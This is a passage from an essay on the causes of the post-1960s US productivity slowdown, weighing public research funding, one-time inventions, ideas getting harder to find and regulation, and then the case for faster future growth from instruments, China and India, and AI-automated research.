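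NASA counts as a civilian agency, and in dollar terms it accounts for by far the largest part of the increases that Fieldhouse and Mertens study. But most of its money in the 1960s went to contractors for development, the kind of work expected to produce the fewest spillovers, and Kantor and Whalley found no spillovers from NASA's spending. Fieldhouse and Mertens therefore repeated their analysis without NASA, and again with NASA alone. TFP eventually rose by about 0.2 per cent in both cases, although the gains from NASA took longer to appear.

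This is only partly reassuring, because the margins of error become much wider without NASA. In the version that treats defence and civilian research separately, excluding NASA also leaves the effect of civilian research indistinguishable from zero. The results also weaken when the researchers leave out the years around 1960. The precision of their estimate therefore depends heavily on one surge in one country's spending, at a time when much else was changing.

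The NASA result and the county study could both be right if NASA's benefits came through knowledge that spread across the whole country, through its university and laboratory work, or through industries outside manufacturing. Chips are a plausible example of such knowledge. But the national figures for NASA may also include growth that had other causes. The evidence for high returns is stronger for medical and basic research, where studies of individual programmes also find them, than for the Moon landing.

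This complicates premise 3, that war, the Cold War and the space race drove mid-century progress. The best national estimates attribute productivity gains to research classed as nondefence, but Congress paid for much of that research because of the Cold War. The Soviet threat could therefore have raised American productivity through NASA and science funding even if weapons research did little.

### The share of the slowdown

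Public research spending rose in dollars after the 1960s, but its contribution to productivity growth could still have shrunk, because in growth accounting that contribution depends on how fast the stock of research grows. If a 1 per cent larger stock raises productivity by 0.1 per cent, a stock that grows by 5 per cent a year adds 0.5 percentage points to annual productivity growth, and one that grows by 2 per cent adds 0.2.

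Fieldhouse and Mertens applied this reasoning to public infrastructure and non-defence research. The table uses their middle assumption about how productive infrastructure is. Their TFP series is adjusted for utilisation, so it differs slightly from the official one.

| Percentage points a year | 1947–69 | 1970–89 | 1990–2009 | 2010–21 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TFP growth | 1.98 | 0.98 | 1.15 | 0.87 |
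| From government research | 0.48 | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| From public infrastructure | 0.33 | 0.19 | 0.19 | 0.09 |
| From everything else | 1.17 | 0.54 | 0.77 | 0.59 |

TFP growth fell by 1.00 point between the first two periods. The contribution of research fell by 0.23 points and that of infrastructure by 0.14, a total of 0.37. Under other reasonable assumptions about infrastructure, the total ranges from 0.36 to 0.43. Slower growth in all public capital therefore explains roughly two-fifths of the first slowdown, and research alone explains between a fifth and a quarter (0.22 to 0.25 points).

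Dyèvre's estimate of a third is higher but less reliable, because so much of it depends on the model. If public research had kept contributing as much after 1969 as before, TFP would have grown by about 1.2 per cent a year in 1970–89 instead of 1.0. That would have been a real improvement, but still a large slowdown from nearly 2 per cent.

Two of Fieldhouse and Mertens's assumptions could bias the estimated public share of the slowdown in opposite directions. They assume that defence research contributed nothing to productivity. If it did contribute, the public share is probably larger, since military research was another main target of the cuts after the 1960s. They also assume that each addition to infrastructure was equally useful throughout. The economist John Fernald has argued that the motorways of the late 1950s and 1960s gave a large boost that more roads could not repeat. If he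 is right, some of the growth that the table attributes to research came from roads.

The first column is also relevant to premise 3. Even in 1947–69, when public research was growing fastest, it accounted for about a quarter of TFP growth. Public capital of both kinds explains little of the very fast growth just after the war. Fieldhouse and Mertens think wartime research may explain some of it, but their data begin too late to test this. Their explanation would fit Gross and Sampat's finding that patenting kept rising for decades in the places with the most wartime contracts.

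Public research does not help explain the second slowdown. It contributed 0.19 points a year to TFP growth in both 1990–2009 and 2010–21, while TFP growth fell by 0.28 points between the two periods. Infrastructure accounts for about a third of that fall. By this accounting, a surge in public research did not cause the revival of the late 1990s either, though military spending decades earlier contributed a good deal to the development of computers and the internet.

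The long lags also apply to decisions governments make now. NCSES puts the federal research budget, including laboratories and equipment, at about $189 billion in 2025, and the White House proposed $154 billion for 2026. The proposal would have cut health research by 36 per cent and general science by 31 per cent, but defence research by only 3 per cent. Congress sets the final amounts. If Fieldhouse and Mertens are right about the lag, a cut made in 2026 would affect productivity mainly between 2034 and 2041.

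## Other explanations of a slowdown: one-time inventions, harder ideas, regulation

Slower growth in public research probably explains about a quarter of the slowdown after 1973, so most of it must have other causes. Three of the main explanations have little to do with war or public money. Robert Gordon thinks the most valuable inventions could happen only once. Other economists think each new idea takes more effort to find than the last, and Hanlon blames regulation and fear of risk.

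### Inventions that can happen only once

Gordon notes in his 2012 paper that in 1885 a typical housewife in North Carolina walked 148 miles a year carrying some 35 tons of water. Running water ended that work, a gain that could happen only once. The same is true of the increase in travel speed from horse to jet, and of the change from houses that were freezing or sweltering to houses with an even temperature all year.

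A one-time change raises productivity to a new level but can't keep raising it. Suppose running water saves each household ten hours a week and takes 50 years to reach every home. The total time saved grows for 50 years and then levels off, although every household keeps its ten hours.

The dates fit well for plumbing. According to the census, about 45 per cent of American homes lacked complete plumbing in 1940 and only about 7 per cent in 1970, so this improvement was nearly finished when productivity growth slowed.

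*A Return to Political Economy*, a review of Gordon's 2016 book in American Affairs, groups the inventions he discusses by period. Electric light, cars, telephones, sewers and refrigeration came in 1870–1940, and television, antibiotics and motorways in 1940–70. Microwave ovens, personal computers, mobile phones and the internet came later. Gordon estimates that output per hour grew 1.5 per cent a year in 1890–1920, 2.82 per cent in 1920–70 and 1.62 per cent since. The reviewer doubts that records of hours and capital from the 1890s are good enough for the comparison with 1890–1920, but finds the slowdown since 1970 hard to deny.

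Cowen argues that Americans had already picked the "low-hanging fruit", which in Hanlon's summary included unused land, mass education and the practical use of nineteenth-century science. Only the last of these is technology. Official TFP figures already adjust for education, so slower gains in schooling can't explain much of the fall in TFP growth.

People have announced such limits before and been wrong. Alvin Hansen coined the term "secular stagnation" in the 1930s, just before what American Affairs calls a period of dramatic dynamism. Hanlon cites a weaker example, Lord Kelvin's supposed declaration in 1900, a few years before Einstein's first great papers, that physics was more or less over. There is no good evidence that Kelvin said this, and in a lecture that year he described two serious unsolved problems in physics.

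A list of failed predictions is weak evidence on its own that more inventions will come, because it leaves out the predictions that came true. For example, anyone who said in 1960 that ordinary airliners would get no faster was right. The failures do show that people are bad at foreseeing inventions.

A better form of the objection is that every invention happens only once. The railway replaced the stagecoach once, and in 1870 a pessimist could have said, correctly, that nobody would repeat that leap. Growth continued because people invented other things. Gordon therefore also has to show that fewer inventions of equal value have appeared since 1970. His lists suggest this, but he chose what to put on them, and recent inventions are hard to judge so soon.

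His argument is most convincing where progress has a natural limit. American infant mortality fell from about 100 deaths per 1,000 births in 1915 to 20 in 1970, so preventing all the remaining deaths would have been only a quarter as large an improvement. By contrast, doctors can still do so little about dementia that nearly all the possible gains lie ahead.

### Ideas that take more effort to find

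Research productivity is the rate of improvement in a technology divided by the research effort put into it. Bloom, Jones and colleagues measured it in several fields in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2017), which the *American Economic Review* published in 2020. For most fields, they measured effort as an "effective number of researchers", which is research spending divided by the wage of skilled workers. As the OECD explains, this isn't a headcount, since some of the money pays for equipment and materials. The figures below come from the 2017 version.

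| What improved | Period | Research effort | Research productivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors per chip | 1971–2014 | up 18-fold | down 18-fold |
| Corn yield, seed research only | 1969–2009 | up 23-fold | down 52-fold |
| Corn yield, with crop protection | 1969–2009 | up 5-fold | down 12-fold |
| Cotton yield, with crop protection | 1969–2009 | up 1.7-fold | up about 1.7-fold |
| New drugs approved | 1970–2014 | up 9-fold | down 5-fold |
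| Heart-disease deaths, all papers | 1968–2011 | up 5-fold | down 5-fold |
| Cancer deaths, all papers | 1975–2006 | up 3.5-fold | down 1.2-fold |
| Cancer deaths, clinical trials only | 1975–2006 | up 14-fold | down 5-fold |
| TFP, whole American economy | 1930s–2000s | up 23-fold | down 41-fold |

The size of the fall depends on what counts as research. For chips it ranges from 8-fold to 26-fold, depending on how much of each company's spending is counted as work on making chips denser. For the two diseases, Bloom and colleagues measured effort by the number of scientific papers and results by the years of life saved. The fall for cancer is small if they count all papers and much larger if they count only those on clinical trials. Cancer research also became more productive until the mid-1980s, so ideas in a field can get easier to find before they get harder.

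Falling research productivity doesn't have to slow progress. The number of transistors on a chip kept doubling every two years because companies kept spending more on research. A simple equation shows how much more research steady growth needs:

g = aS / A^b

Here A is the level of technology, g is its growth rate, S is research effort, a is a constant, and b measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If b is zero, a fixed number of researchers can produce steady growth forever, but if b is above zero, each advance raises A, which makes the next one harder.

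For g to stay constant, S has to grow as fast as A^b. Since A grows at rate g, A^b grows at about b × g, so:

growth of research effort = b × g

If b is 3, for example, research effort must grow by 6 per cent a year to keep technology growing by 2 per cent a year. If research effort stops growing, technology's growth rate halves to 1 per cent after about 17 years and falls to 0.5 per cent after 50. Because the rate never reaches zero, progress slows but does not stall.

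Bloom and colleagues estimate that b, which measures how quickly ideas get harder to find as technology improves, is 0.2 for chips and 3.4 for the whole economy. Each doubling of chip density therefore needed only about 15 per cent more research than the one before. Research productivity in chips still fell a long way because density doubled more than twenty times.

The same figures suggest how harder ideas could have contributed to the slowdown. Research effort grew by about 5 per cent a year between the 1930s and the 1980s, but by only about 2.5 per cent a year from then to the 2000s. With b at 3.4, this slower growth in research would eventually cut TFP growth from about 1.5 to 0.7 per cent a year, which matches the average since 1973. The match is weaker evidence than it would otherwise be, because the estimate of b comes from much of the same data.

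The timing is a bigger problem for the harder-ideas explanation. In the equation, slower growth in research lowers TFP growth gradually, taking about 16 years to get halfway from 1.5 to 0.7 per cent. Actual TFP growth dropped by more than four-fifths after 1973 and then revived in 1995. Research productivity had also been falling since the 1930s, all through the Golden Quarter. Harder ideas are a plausible cause of a long, slow decline, but something else must have caused the sudden break.

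### The burden of knowledge

Benjamin Jones, an economist who is not one of Bloom's co-authors, offers a reason why ideas might get harder to find. In *The Burden of Knowledge and the "Death of the Renaissance Man"* (2009), he argues that as knowledge accumulates, each generation has more to learn before it can add anything. Researchers can study for longer, which leaves fewer years for research. They can also specialise, but then they need a team for problems that one person could once have solved alone.

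Inventors' careers fit this account. Bloom and colleagues note that Jones found inventors were first patenting at older ages and research teams were growing. On average, Nobel Prize winners and great inventors also made their main contributions about six years later in life at the end of the twentieth century than at the start. A researcher who started at 31 instead of 25 and retired at 65 would lose 15 per cent of a 40-year career.

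But these trends could have other causes. Universities may require longer training than the work needs, and large teams may form because equipment is expensive or communication is cheap. New knowledge can also reduce how much researchers have to learn, since a good theory replaces many separate facts. AI could reduce it further by doing some of their work.

### Whether ideas or growth became harder to find

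Bloom's results depend on measuring progress in percentages. Equitable Growth's *Should-Read*, a short comment on the paper, asks why percentage growth should be the benchmark, and Philippon's finding that TFP rises by constant amounts gives some reason to doubt that it should. Bloom and colleagues concede that "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?" would in some ways be a more accurate title for their paper.

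Measuring research productivity by absolute instead of percentage gains reverses the result for chips. The percentage gain per researcher fell 18-fold between 1971 and 2014, but a researcher in 2014 added more than 100,000 times as many transistors to a chip each year as one in 1971. Corn yields only about doubled, so counting bushels instead of percentages makes much less difference, and research productivity would still be down by a factor of about 26.

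Alston and Pardey (2022), in *Are Ideas Really Getting Harder to Find?*, object that Bloom's team divided each year's productivity growth by the same year's research. Research adds to a stock of knowledge that raises productivity over many years and gradually becomes obsolete. The criticism is fair, but if research grew at a steady rate, a delay alone would make research productivity look too low by the same proportion every year, which wouldn't create a downward trend. Obsolescence is a more serious problem, because some farm research only keeps yields from falling as pests adapt, and that work doesn't show up as growth.

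TFP is also a poor measure of ideas because it misses those that people don't adopt. In a hypothetical example from an essay in the magazine Asterisk, farmers never buy a series of excellent new seeds because they haven't heard of them or don't want the risk. Yields would stop rising, and Bloom's method would show a shortage of ideas even though the new seeds existed.

In *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, first released in 2025, Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026) linked patents to American firms from 1977 to 2021. They examined separately how well research produced patents and how well patents produced growth.

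Neither step had weakened. By the end of the period, firms were getting about 1.5 times as many patents per research dollar, after inflation, as at the start. In the late 1970s, a firm that spent 10 per cent more on research typically got about 2.5 per cent more patents, and by the 2010s it got about 4.6 per cent more. When a firm's stock of patents grew 10 percentage points faster over five years, its sales per worker grew 1.2 points faster in 1977–82 and 3.7 points faster in 2012–17. The part of growth that firms shared, regardless of their patenting, did fall, mostly after 2002.

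The two sets of results conflict less than the papers' titles suggest, because Bloom's team measures growth rates and Fort's mostly counts patents. Suppose a firm with 100 patents spends $1 million on research and gets 10 more, so its stock grows by 10 per cent. Later it has 900 patents, spends $3 million and gets 45 more, so its stock grows by 5 per cent. The firm now gets 50 per cent more patents per dollar, but its growth rate per dollar is a sixth of what it was. Fort and colleagues partly answer this by showing that the country's total stock of patents grew faster over the period, but firms also became more willing to patent after 1980.

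Their data also begin four years after the productivity slowdown of 1973, so they can't explain it. They are more useful for explaining the slowdown after 2004, but patents are only one kind of idea, and Fort and colleagues accept that other ideas may matter more and have become harder to find.

If firms are still finding good ideas, weaker competition may be keeping those ideas from spreading. Asterisk cites work by Ryan Decker and colleagues, who found that the average firm's productivity kept growing at its old rate while less productive firms gained market share. Suppose one firm produces $100 of output per hour worked and another produces $50. If the more productive firm's share of total hours falls from 60 to 40 per cent, average output per hour drops from $80 to $70, even though neither firm has become less productive.

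Ando, Bessen and Wang (2025) found in *The Rising Returns to R&D* that returns to research in American manufacturing rose sharply between 1976 and 2018, but that research also became obsolete faster and rivalry between firms increased. If a new product mainly takes customers from an existing one, the research behind it can be very profitable for the firm but add little to the economy.

### Regulation and fear of risk

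Hanlon argues that governments and companies today would refuse to take many of the risks they took in the 1950s and 1960s. The smallpox vaccination campaign probably killed several thousand people, though it saved tens of millions. Companies rushed new medicines to market, and a few, such as thalidomide, were disasters, but he thinks the overall result was a medical boom. He believes Apollo could hardly happen now because its astronauts had around a 2 per cent chance of dying. NASA's Artemis II flight weakens that example, and funding explains the long gap between the two programmes at least as well as risk does.

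Hanlon's figures on medicines are better evidence, but the rise from less than eight years to nearly 13 includes the trials that test whether a drug works, and most candidates fail them. American regulators roughly halved their own review times in the 1990s, after Congress let them charge companies fees and hire more staff. Drug research still got less efficient until about 2010, so slow reviews can't have been the main cause.

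J. Storrs Hall, an American engineer, extends the argument to energy in *Where Is My Flying Car?* (2018). American energy use per person rose for more than a century and then levelled off in the 1970s. Hall thinks that with abundant nuclear power and fewer rules, people could have had flying cars, and he blames regulators, lawsuits and growing hostility to energy use. But energy use also levelled off because oil prices quadrupled in 1973–74 and people bought more efficient cars and appliances. A refrigerator that uses half the electricity is an improvement, but it lowers energy use per person and so looks like a decline on Hall's measure.

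The decline in light aircraft shipments gives his case some support. American manufacturers shipped nearly 18,000 planes in 1978 and fewer than 1,000 in 1994, partly because lawsuits had made insurance expensive. Congress limited the manufacturers' liability in 1994, but shipments recovered to only a few thousand a year, so the lawsuits were probably only part of the problem.

Nuclear power is the best example of regulation raising costs. After inflation, American reactors begun in the 1970s cost several times as much as those begun in the late 1960s, and regulators often changed the requirements during construction. The technology didn't make this increase inevitable, since South Korea later built similar reactors repeatedly without one. The American industry's collapse began before the accidents at Three Mile Island in 1979 and Chernobyl in 1986, although Hanlon blames the public reaction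 to them. Electricity companies eventually cancelled every reactor they ordered between 1974 and 1978, partly because demand for electricity was growing much more slowly than they had expected.

For the economy as a whole, the measured cost of new rules was modest. The economist Edward Denison estimated in 1978 that pollution controls and workplace safety rules had lowered American productivity by 1.4 per cent between 1967 and 1975. That is a little under 0.2 percentage points a year, or roughly a tenth of the fall in TFP growth after 1973. His estimate includes what firms spent to comply but not the inventions they never attempted, which nobody can count. The rules also made air cleaner and work safer, benefits that productivity figures mostly leave out.

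Another difficulty for the regulation argument is that productivity growth also fell after 1973 in Western Europe and Japan, which had different regulators and courts from the United States. Supporters can reasonably reply that rich countries tightened their rules at about the same time. Most introduced stricter drug testing after thalidomide, and the United States set up a national environmental agency in 1970, followed by Japan in 1971. Supporters can also argue that American rules could have slowed other countries by leaving them fewer American inventions to copy.

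Those answers work less well after 1995, when American productivity growth revived without any general repeal of the rules. The first slowdown began at the same time in several countries, which is easier to explain by causes that crossed borders, such as higher oil prices and the end of Europe's and Japan's catch-up with the United States. Oil can't be the whole answer, because its price collapsed in 1986 and fast growth didn't return for another nine years. Regulation probably did great harm in a few fields, especially nuclear power, but much less to productivity overall.

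### If public research returned to its 1960s share

Restoring federal research spending to its 1964 share of GDP would roughly triple it and raise total American research spending by over a third. The explanations of a slowdown imply different results from this increase.

If war mattered mainly because it made governments pay for research, peacetime research funding should restore some of the lost growth. If it mattered because armed forces urgently needed new technology and bought it early in its development, as Ruttan argued, ordinary research grants would achieve much less.

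If Gordon is right, more research funding should have only a small effect on incomes. Researchers would make discoveries, but running water can be introduced only once. He would be wrong if the funding produced several new inventions as important as running water.

If ideas are getting harder to find, more research raises the growth rate only temporarily. With b at 3.4, a permanent increase of about a third in research effort would eventually leave the level of technology about 9 per cent higher than it would otherwise have been. Growth would then return to its old rate, because each advance makes further ones harder. Fort and colleagues note that in models of this kind, innovation policy can't change long-run growth. The 9 per cent figure assumes that public money adds to private research and is equally productive. If public research produces more spillovers, as the evidence suggests, the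 gain would be larger.

If regulation is the main obstacle, discoveries should increase much more than products do, and lightly regulated fields such as software should get most of the benefit. Weak competition would have a similar effect, but the gap between patents and productivity should then be widest in industries where a few firms dominate.

Fieldhouse and Mertens found that non-defence research raises TFP after 8 to 15 years, which is evidence against any view that funding can't raise productivity. Their finding doesn't show whether the rise in growth is temporary or permanent, because they followed productivity for only 15 years after each change in funding, and in the equation the extra growth takes several decades to fade.

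## The case that progress will continue

A past slowdown doesn't show that progress will stay slow, and many economists expect it to continue or speed up. They give four main reasons. Better instruments let scientists return to fields that seemed exhausted. Each new idea increases the number of possible combinations of ideas. Some recent inventions may not have produced their benefits yet. The world will also have more researchers, first from China and India and then from AI.

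### Better instruments

Joel Mokyr, an economic historian at Northwestern University, shared the 2025 Nobel prize in economics. In his Nobel lecture, *The Past and Future of Innovation* (2025), he argues that science and technology improve each other. Scientific knowledge helps engineers build better things, including instruments that lead to more science.

New tools can reopen a scientific field. After Evangelista Torricelli discovered atmospheric pressure in 1643, Otto von Guericke built a vacuum pump, and work on vacuums led to Denis Papin's model steam engine of 1707. Microscopes are a better example. Early ones gave blurred images with false colours, until Joseph Jackson Lister produced a lens in 1830 that corrected both faults. Biologists could then see bacteria clearly, which helped them show that germs cause disease. In the twentieth century, scientists learned to work out the structure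 of molecules by passing X-rays through crystals. This technique helped reveal the structure of DNA in 1953 and has led to more than 20 Nobel prizes.

Mokyr uses these cases to answer Gordon. Even if people have picked the low-hanging fruit, he says, science keeps giving them taller ladders, and the best fruit may be near the top.

The examples show that the feedback exists but not how strong it is. Between 1980 and 2010, drug researchers got far better computers, microscopes and DNA sequencers, yet the number of new drugs per research dollar fell by about 90%, a decline Mokyr includes in his lecture. Bloom's estimate of how quickly ideas get harder to find also covers decades of improving instruments, so it already accounts for their help. For progress to speed up, future instruments would have to help more than the electron microscope, the laser and the computer did.

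Mokyr admits that he can't be sure. He worries that institutions won't adapt quickly enough, and that populism, trade barriers and immigration rules will hold scientists back. He considers these bigger threats than the debt and ageing population in Gordon's forecast.

### Combinations of ideas

In *Recombinant Growth* (1998), the economist Martin Weitzman treated new ideas as combinations of old ones. Gutenberg's printing press, for example, combined movable type, ink and paper with a wine press. The number of possible combinations grows much faster than the number of ideas.

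| Ideas | Possible pairs | Possible combinations of two or more |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 | 26 |
| 10 | 45 | 1,013 |
| 20 | 190 | 1,048,555 |

Weitzman concluded that growth is limited less by people's ability to think of new ideas than by their capacity to turn possible ideas into usable ones. Suppose a country has 100 ideas, which make 4,950 pairs, and 50 researchers who can each test one pair a year. If one pair in ten works, they add five ideas a year, so the stock grows by 5 per cent in the first year. Twenty years later there are 200 ideas and 19,900 pairs, but the same researchers still add five ideas a year, so growth has fallen to 2.5 per cent. Philippon found the same pattern in productivity.

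So combination is a good reason to think people won't run out of things to invent, but it doesn't rule out a slowdown. The share of combinations that work could also fall. Teng, an economist at Yale, suggests that recombining old ideas may crowd out fundamentally new ones, and there is little evidence yet on which effect is larger.

Computers can relieve part of the limit by screening combinations before anyone tests them. Mokyr cites GNoME, a Google DeepMind AI system that identified 2.2 million new crystal structures. Chemists have made only a tiny fraction of these, and the rest can't be used in better batteries until someone makes them. As screening gets easier, progress is limited by how quickly laboratories can make and test the candidates.

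### Delayed returns

General-purpose technologies can take decades to raise productivity, because firms have to reorganise before they can use them well. Thomas Edison opened his first New York power station in 1882, but electric motors supplied only about 5 per cent of the power in American factories in 1900. At first, many owners replaced the steam engine with one large motor that drove the same overhead shafts and belts, which saved little. They gained much more when they gave each machine its own motor and arranged the machines in the order of the work. Factories completed the change only in the 1940s, according to Rinehart's (2026) testimony to the Senate Banking Committee, which drew on research by the economic historian Paul David.

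Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Syverson call the resulting pattern the productivity J-curve. Measured productivity dips while firms reorganise and rises once the new methods work. Suppose a firm's staff work 100 hours and produce $100 of goods. They then spend 10 of those hours redesigning the work around a new tool, so output drops to $90. Measured productivity falls by 10 per cent because the accounts don't count the redesign as output. When the redesign is finished, the same 100 hours produce $115, and measured productivity rises by 28 per cent from its low point.

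Some firms may be at the low point with AI now. In Feng's *AI真的提高了生产力了吗？* (2026), from the Chinese business news site Yicai, the Harvard economist Jason Furman says that some have hired many people to work out how to use AI but have no extra output yet. Most firms haven't adopted it on a large scale, and perhaps one in ten has already gained a lot. Furman expects productivity growth to rise from 1.5 to about 2.5 per cent a year, well short of the 10 per cent that some in Silicon Valley hope for. In the same article, Ilian Mihov, an economist at the business school INSEAD, says there has been no AI miracle and calculates that TFP has been falling in 2026.

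Others think the delay is nearly over. Fortune (2026) reports that Brynjolfsson sees a productivity revival. Stephen Brown of the consultancy Capital Economics makes a similar case using the information and communication industries, where output rose in the third quarter of 2025 while employment fell. But we can infer little about the firms that buy AI from one sector that sells it. Luck's comparison across many industries also found no link between exposure to AI and faster productivity growth, at least up to 2024.

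Brynjolfsson has bet Gordon that American output per hour in private business outside farming will grow by an average of more than 1.8 per cent a year from the start of 2020 to the end of 2029. Andrew McAfee, a friend and business partner of Brynjolfsson's, explains the bet in *AI-driven Productivity Growth Is Here. And It's Just Getting Started*. Brynjolfsson expected AI to speed up growth. Gordon thought 1.8 per cent was out of reach because, by his figures, growth had averaged only 1.1 per cent in the 2010s.

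Gordon is losing so far. Growth since the end of 2019 has averaged 2.1 per cent a year by the estimate Furman gave Feng, and 2.2 per cent by the official one, so Brynjolfsson needs growth of between 1.0 and 1.2 per cent a year from now on to win. A win would show that Gordon's forecast for the decade was too low, but not that AI was the reason, because the bet covers growth from any source, including firms working off surplus staff after the pandemic.

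The J-curve is also hard to disprove. A technology that never raises productivity has early costs too, so without a deadline the argument can be used to excuse weak productivity indefinitely. The gains may also not last. In *AI Productivity Growth Won’t Match the Computer Revolution* (Frey, 2026), the economist Carl Benedikt Frey points out that computers produced one burst of fast growth, which then faded, and he thinks we would be lucky if AI matched it.

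### Researchers in China and India

China had about 700,000 full-time researchers in 2000 and more than 2.5 million in 2022. India, with a similar population, had fewer than 400,000 around 2020. If India reached China's present number, the world's total of roughly 9 million would grow by about a quarter.

That would help, but less than it might seem. If ideas are getting harder to find worldwide as fast as Bloom and colleagues estimate they are in the United States, 25 per cent more research would eventually raise the level of technology by about 7 per cent. The supply of people is also limited. China's population has been shrinking since 2022, and birth rates are falling in most of the world. A country can send a larger share of its people into research, as China has done, but that share can't keep rising indefinitely.

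### Researchers that don't depend on population

AI could remove that limit. A human researcher takes about 25 years to raise and train, and nobody can copy one. A company that has trained an AI model can run as many copies as its computer chips allow. If the copies can do research, they can find ways to make the next model better or cheaper to run. The company can then run more or better AI researchers, which find further improvements.

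The growth equation from the previous section shows when this would make progress accelerate. Suppose research effort S rises with the level of technology A, so that S = A^c. Then:

g = aS / A^b = a × A^(c − b)

The exponent b measures how quickly ideas get harder to find, and c measures how much extra research effort each advance produces. If c is smaller than b, growth slows as technology improves, but if c is larger, growth speeds up even with a constant number of human researchers.

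For the whole economy, b is about 3.4, so research effort has to rise more than tenfold for each doubling of technology. AI software may need a much smaller increase. If AI did all the research, c would be about 1, because doubling the software's efficiency would let the same chips run twice as many copies. Progress in AI software would then accelerate if its b is below 1, but nobody has measured b well for AI software.

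*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) separates two kinds of improvement in AI. Greater capability lets AI do more kinds of research task, and greater efficiency lets the same chips do more research. The paper compares efficiency gains to population growth. Without them, the number of automated researchers stays fixed, which can't keep technology growing at a steady percentage rate if ideas get harder to find. But if capability doesn't improve quickly enough, the number of automated researchers grows until their work is held up by the tasks that only humans can do.

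Economists have used models of this kind to study how fast growth might become. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) gives the most dramatic result. Its model also includes two other effects: advances in one field speed up research in others, and extra income pays for more research. In a simple simulation with software research fully automated and 5 per cent of tasks automated in other sectors, growth became infinite within six years. Growth in a real economy cannot be infinite, so the result means that growth would keep accelerating until it reached a limit the model leaves out.

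Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, asked whether AI progress can already accelerate without more people or chips. They measured AI by the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests. They estimated that progress would sustain its own acceleration if each one-point rise in the index made AI research at least 15 per cent more productive. They put the actual figure at about 9 per cent, based on engineers' reports of how much AI helps them.

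They call this a rough calculation, and engineers may misjudge how much time AI saves them. The researchers also think the figure has been rising, so it could cross the threshold soon. Halperin co-wrote both papers. The results differ mainly because one paper assumes AI has taken over software research, while the other estimates how much AI helps now.

Even a real acceleration might not last. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to improve some parts of its own software faster than others, which would produce growth spurts. If one part already runs at half its maximum efficiency, AI can at most double that part's efficiency. AI might also get much better at tasks with easily checked answers, such as improving code, without getting much better at most paid work.

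### The slowest step

Charles Jones, one of Bloom's co-authors, doubts that automating most research would be enough. Conversable Economist (2026) quotes him saying that a desktop computer now has roughly 100 million times the power of the best computers of the early 1970s, though its owner is not 100 million times more productive. Jones attributes this to what he calls weak links. A project can't finish before its slowest essential step, just as the space shuttle Challenger broke up in 1986 because one rubber seal failed, however well the rest of the shuttle worked.

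If AI could instantly do 80 hours of a 100-hour research project, the other 20 hours would still limit research to five times its current speed. If AI did 95 of the hours, the limit would be 20 times. The limit would disappear only if AI did all 100. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), Jones gives the example of inverting a matrix, a routine calculation that computers finish very quickly, although a person must still decide which matrix to invert.

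Automation has long continued without an explosion in growth. Aghion, Jones and Jones, in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, treat AI as the latest stage of at least 200 years of automation, including the spinning jenny and electricity. Growth was nevertheless roughly steady for most of the twentieth century. As machines make one task cheap, a larger share of production costs goes to the tasks that people still do.

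In *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) estimate that 87 per cent of TFP growth in American private business between 1950 and 2023 would not have happened if firms had stopped automating new tasks in 1950. In their simulations of the future, growth speeds up if automation continues as it has in the past, but only to 2.5 per cent a year by 2075. If the whole economy automates as fast as the computer industry has, incomes in the model become infinite, but not until around 2060.

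These dates are uncertain because Jones and Tonetti used ChatGPT to identify which tasks firms had automated in each period, a step they call heroic. The basic point still holds, because it requires only that people keep doing some essential tasks. Davidson and colleagues reply that weak links don't prevent explosive growth if automation spreads fast enough. So the disagreement is largely about how soon AI can do the last few tasks, and past growth provides little evidence about that.

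Forecasts for the next decade or so are lower than the most dramatic simulations. Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, consider growth above 10 per cent a year extremely unlikely within 10 to 15 years, and 4 to 5 per cent a more reasonable baseline. Even that rate would double national income in about 15 years. They accept that AI's abilities are improving very fast, but argue that double-digit growth also requires AI to automate the whole economy quickly, people to keep spending on what it automates, and firms to find buyers for the extra output. If software became nearly free, for example, people could end up spending most of their money on medical care and housing.

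Daron Acemoglu, an economist at MIT, expects far less. According to *Nobel Laureate Daron Acemoglu on the ‘brainless’ AI discourse* (Lichtenberg, 2026), he puts the gain in TFP at roughly 0.55 per cent over a whole decade. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel expect about 0.7 percentage points every year. Yet MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* points out that both used the same formula, which is roughly:

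gain in TFP = share of the economy affected × average saving in cost

If AI cuts costs by 15 per cent, total factor productivity rises by 0.75 per cent if the saving applies to 5 per cent of the economy, and by 6 per cent if it applies to 40 per cent. Both forecasts date from 2024, and AI can now do many tasks that it couldn't then, which favours the larger one. Both count only savings on existing work and leave out anything new that AI might help invent, so even a correct forecast of this kind would not test the argument about automated research.

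### Institutions and the pace of change

A third view is that AI will transform society, but at a speed set by people and organisations. The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan compared AI with electricity and the internet in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025). They restated the position with Rishi Bommasani in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* in November 2026. They expect AI's abilities to keep improving quickly. But even if AI discovered drugs much faster, patients would still have to wait for clinical trials, which take years.

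Kapoor and colleagues think such delays could be shortened. They ask whether computer simulation could replace some drug tests and how regulators could work differently. The speed of the COVID-19 vaccines supports their view, but trials of a dementia drug would still take years because the disease develops slowly.

They also doubt that AI can yet do research without a clear target. When they had leading AI agents write research papers, expert reviewers firmly rejected the papers. This is compatible with the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, since a computer can check a proof but not whether a research question was worth asking. They describe a gap between AI's performance on checkable and open-ended tasks, and that gap could narrow. They plan to repeat the test with newer models, which is a better way to settle the question than arguing from past technologies.

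### AI investment and Apollo

AI is also a test of premise 3, because private companies are paying for most of it in peacetime. Amazon, Google's parent Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta together spent about $410 billion on buildings and equipment in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026*. The 2026 plans that Fortune reported in October 2026, in *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree...*, add up to as much as $740 billion.

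| Spending in one year | 2026 dollars | Share of US GDP |
|---|---|---|
| NASA, 1966 | about $61 billion | about 0.7% |
| Four technology companies, 2025 | about $420 billion | about 1.3% |
| Four technology companies, 2026 (planned) | up to $740 billion | about 2.3% |

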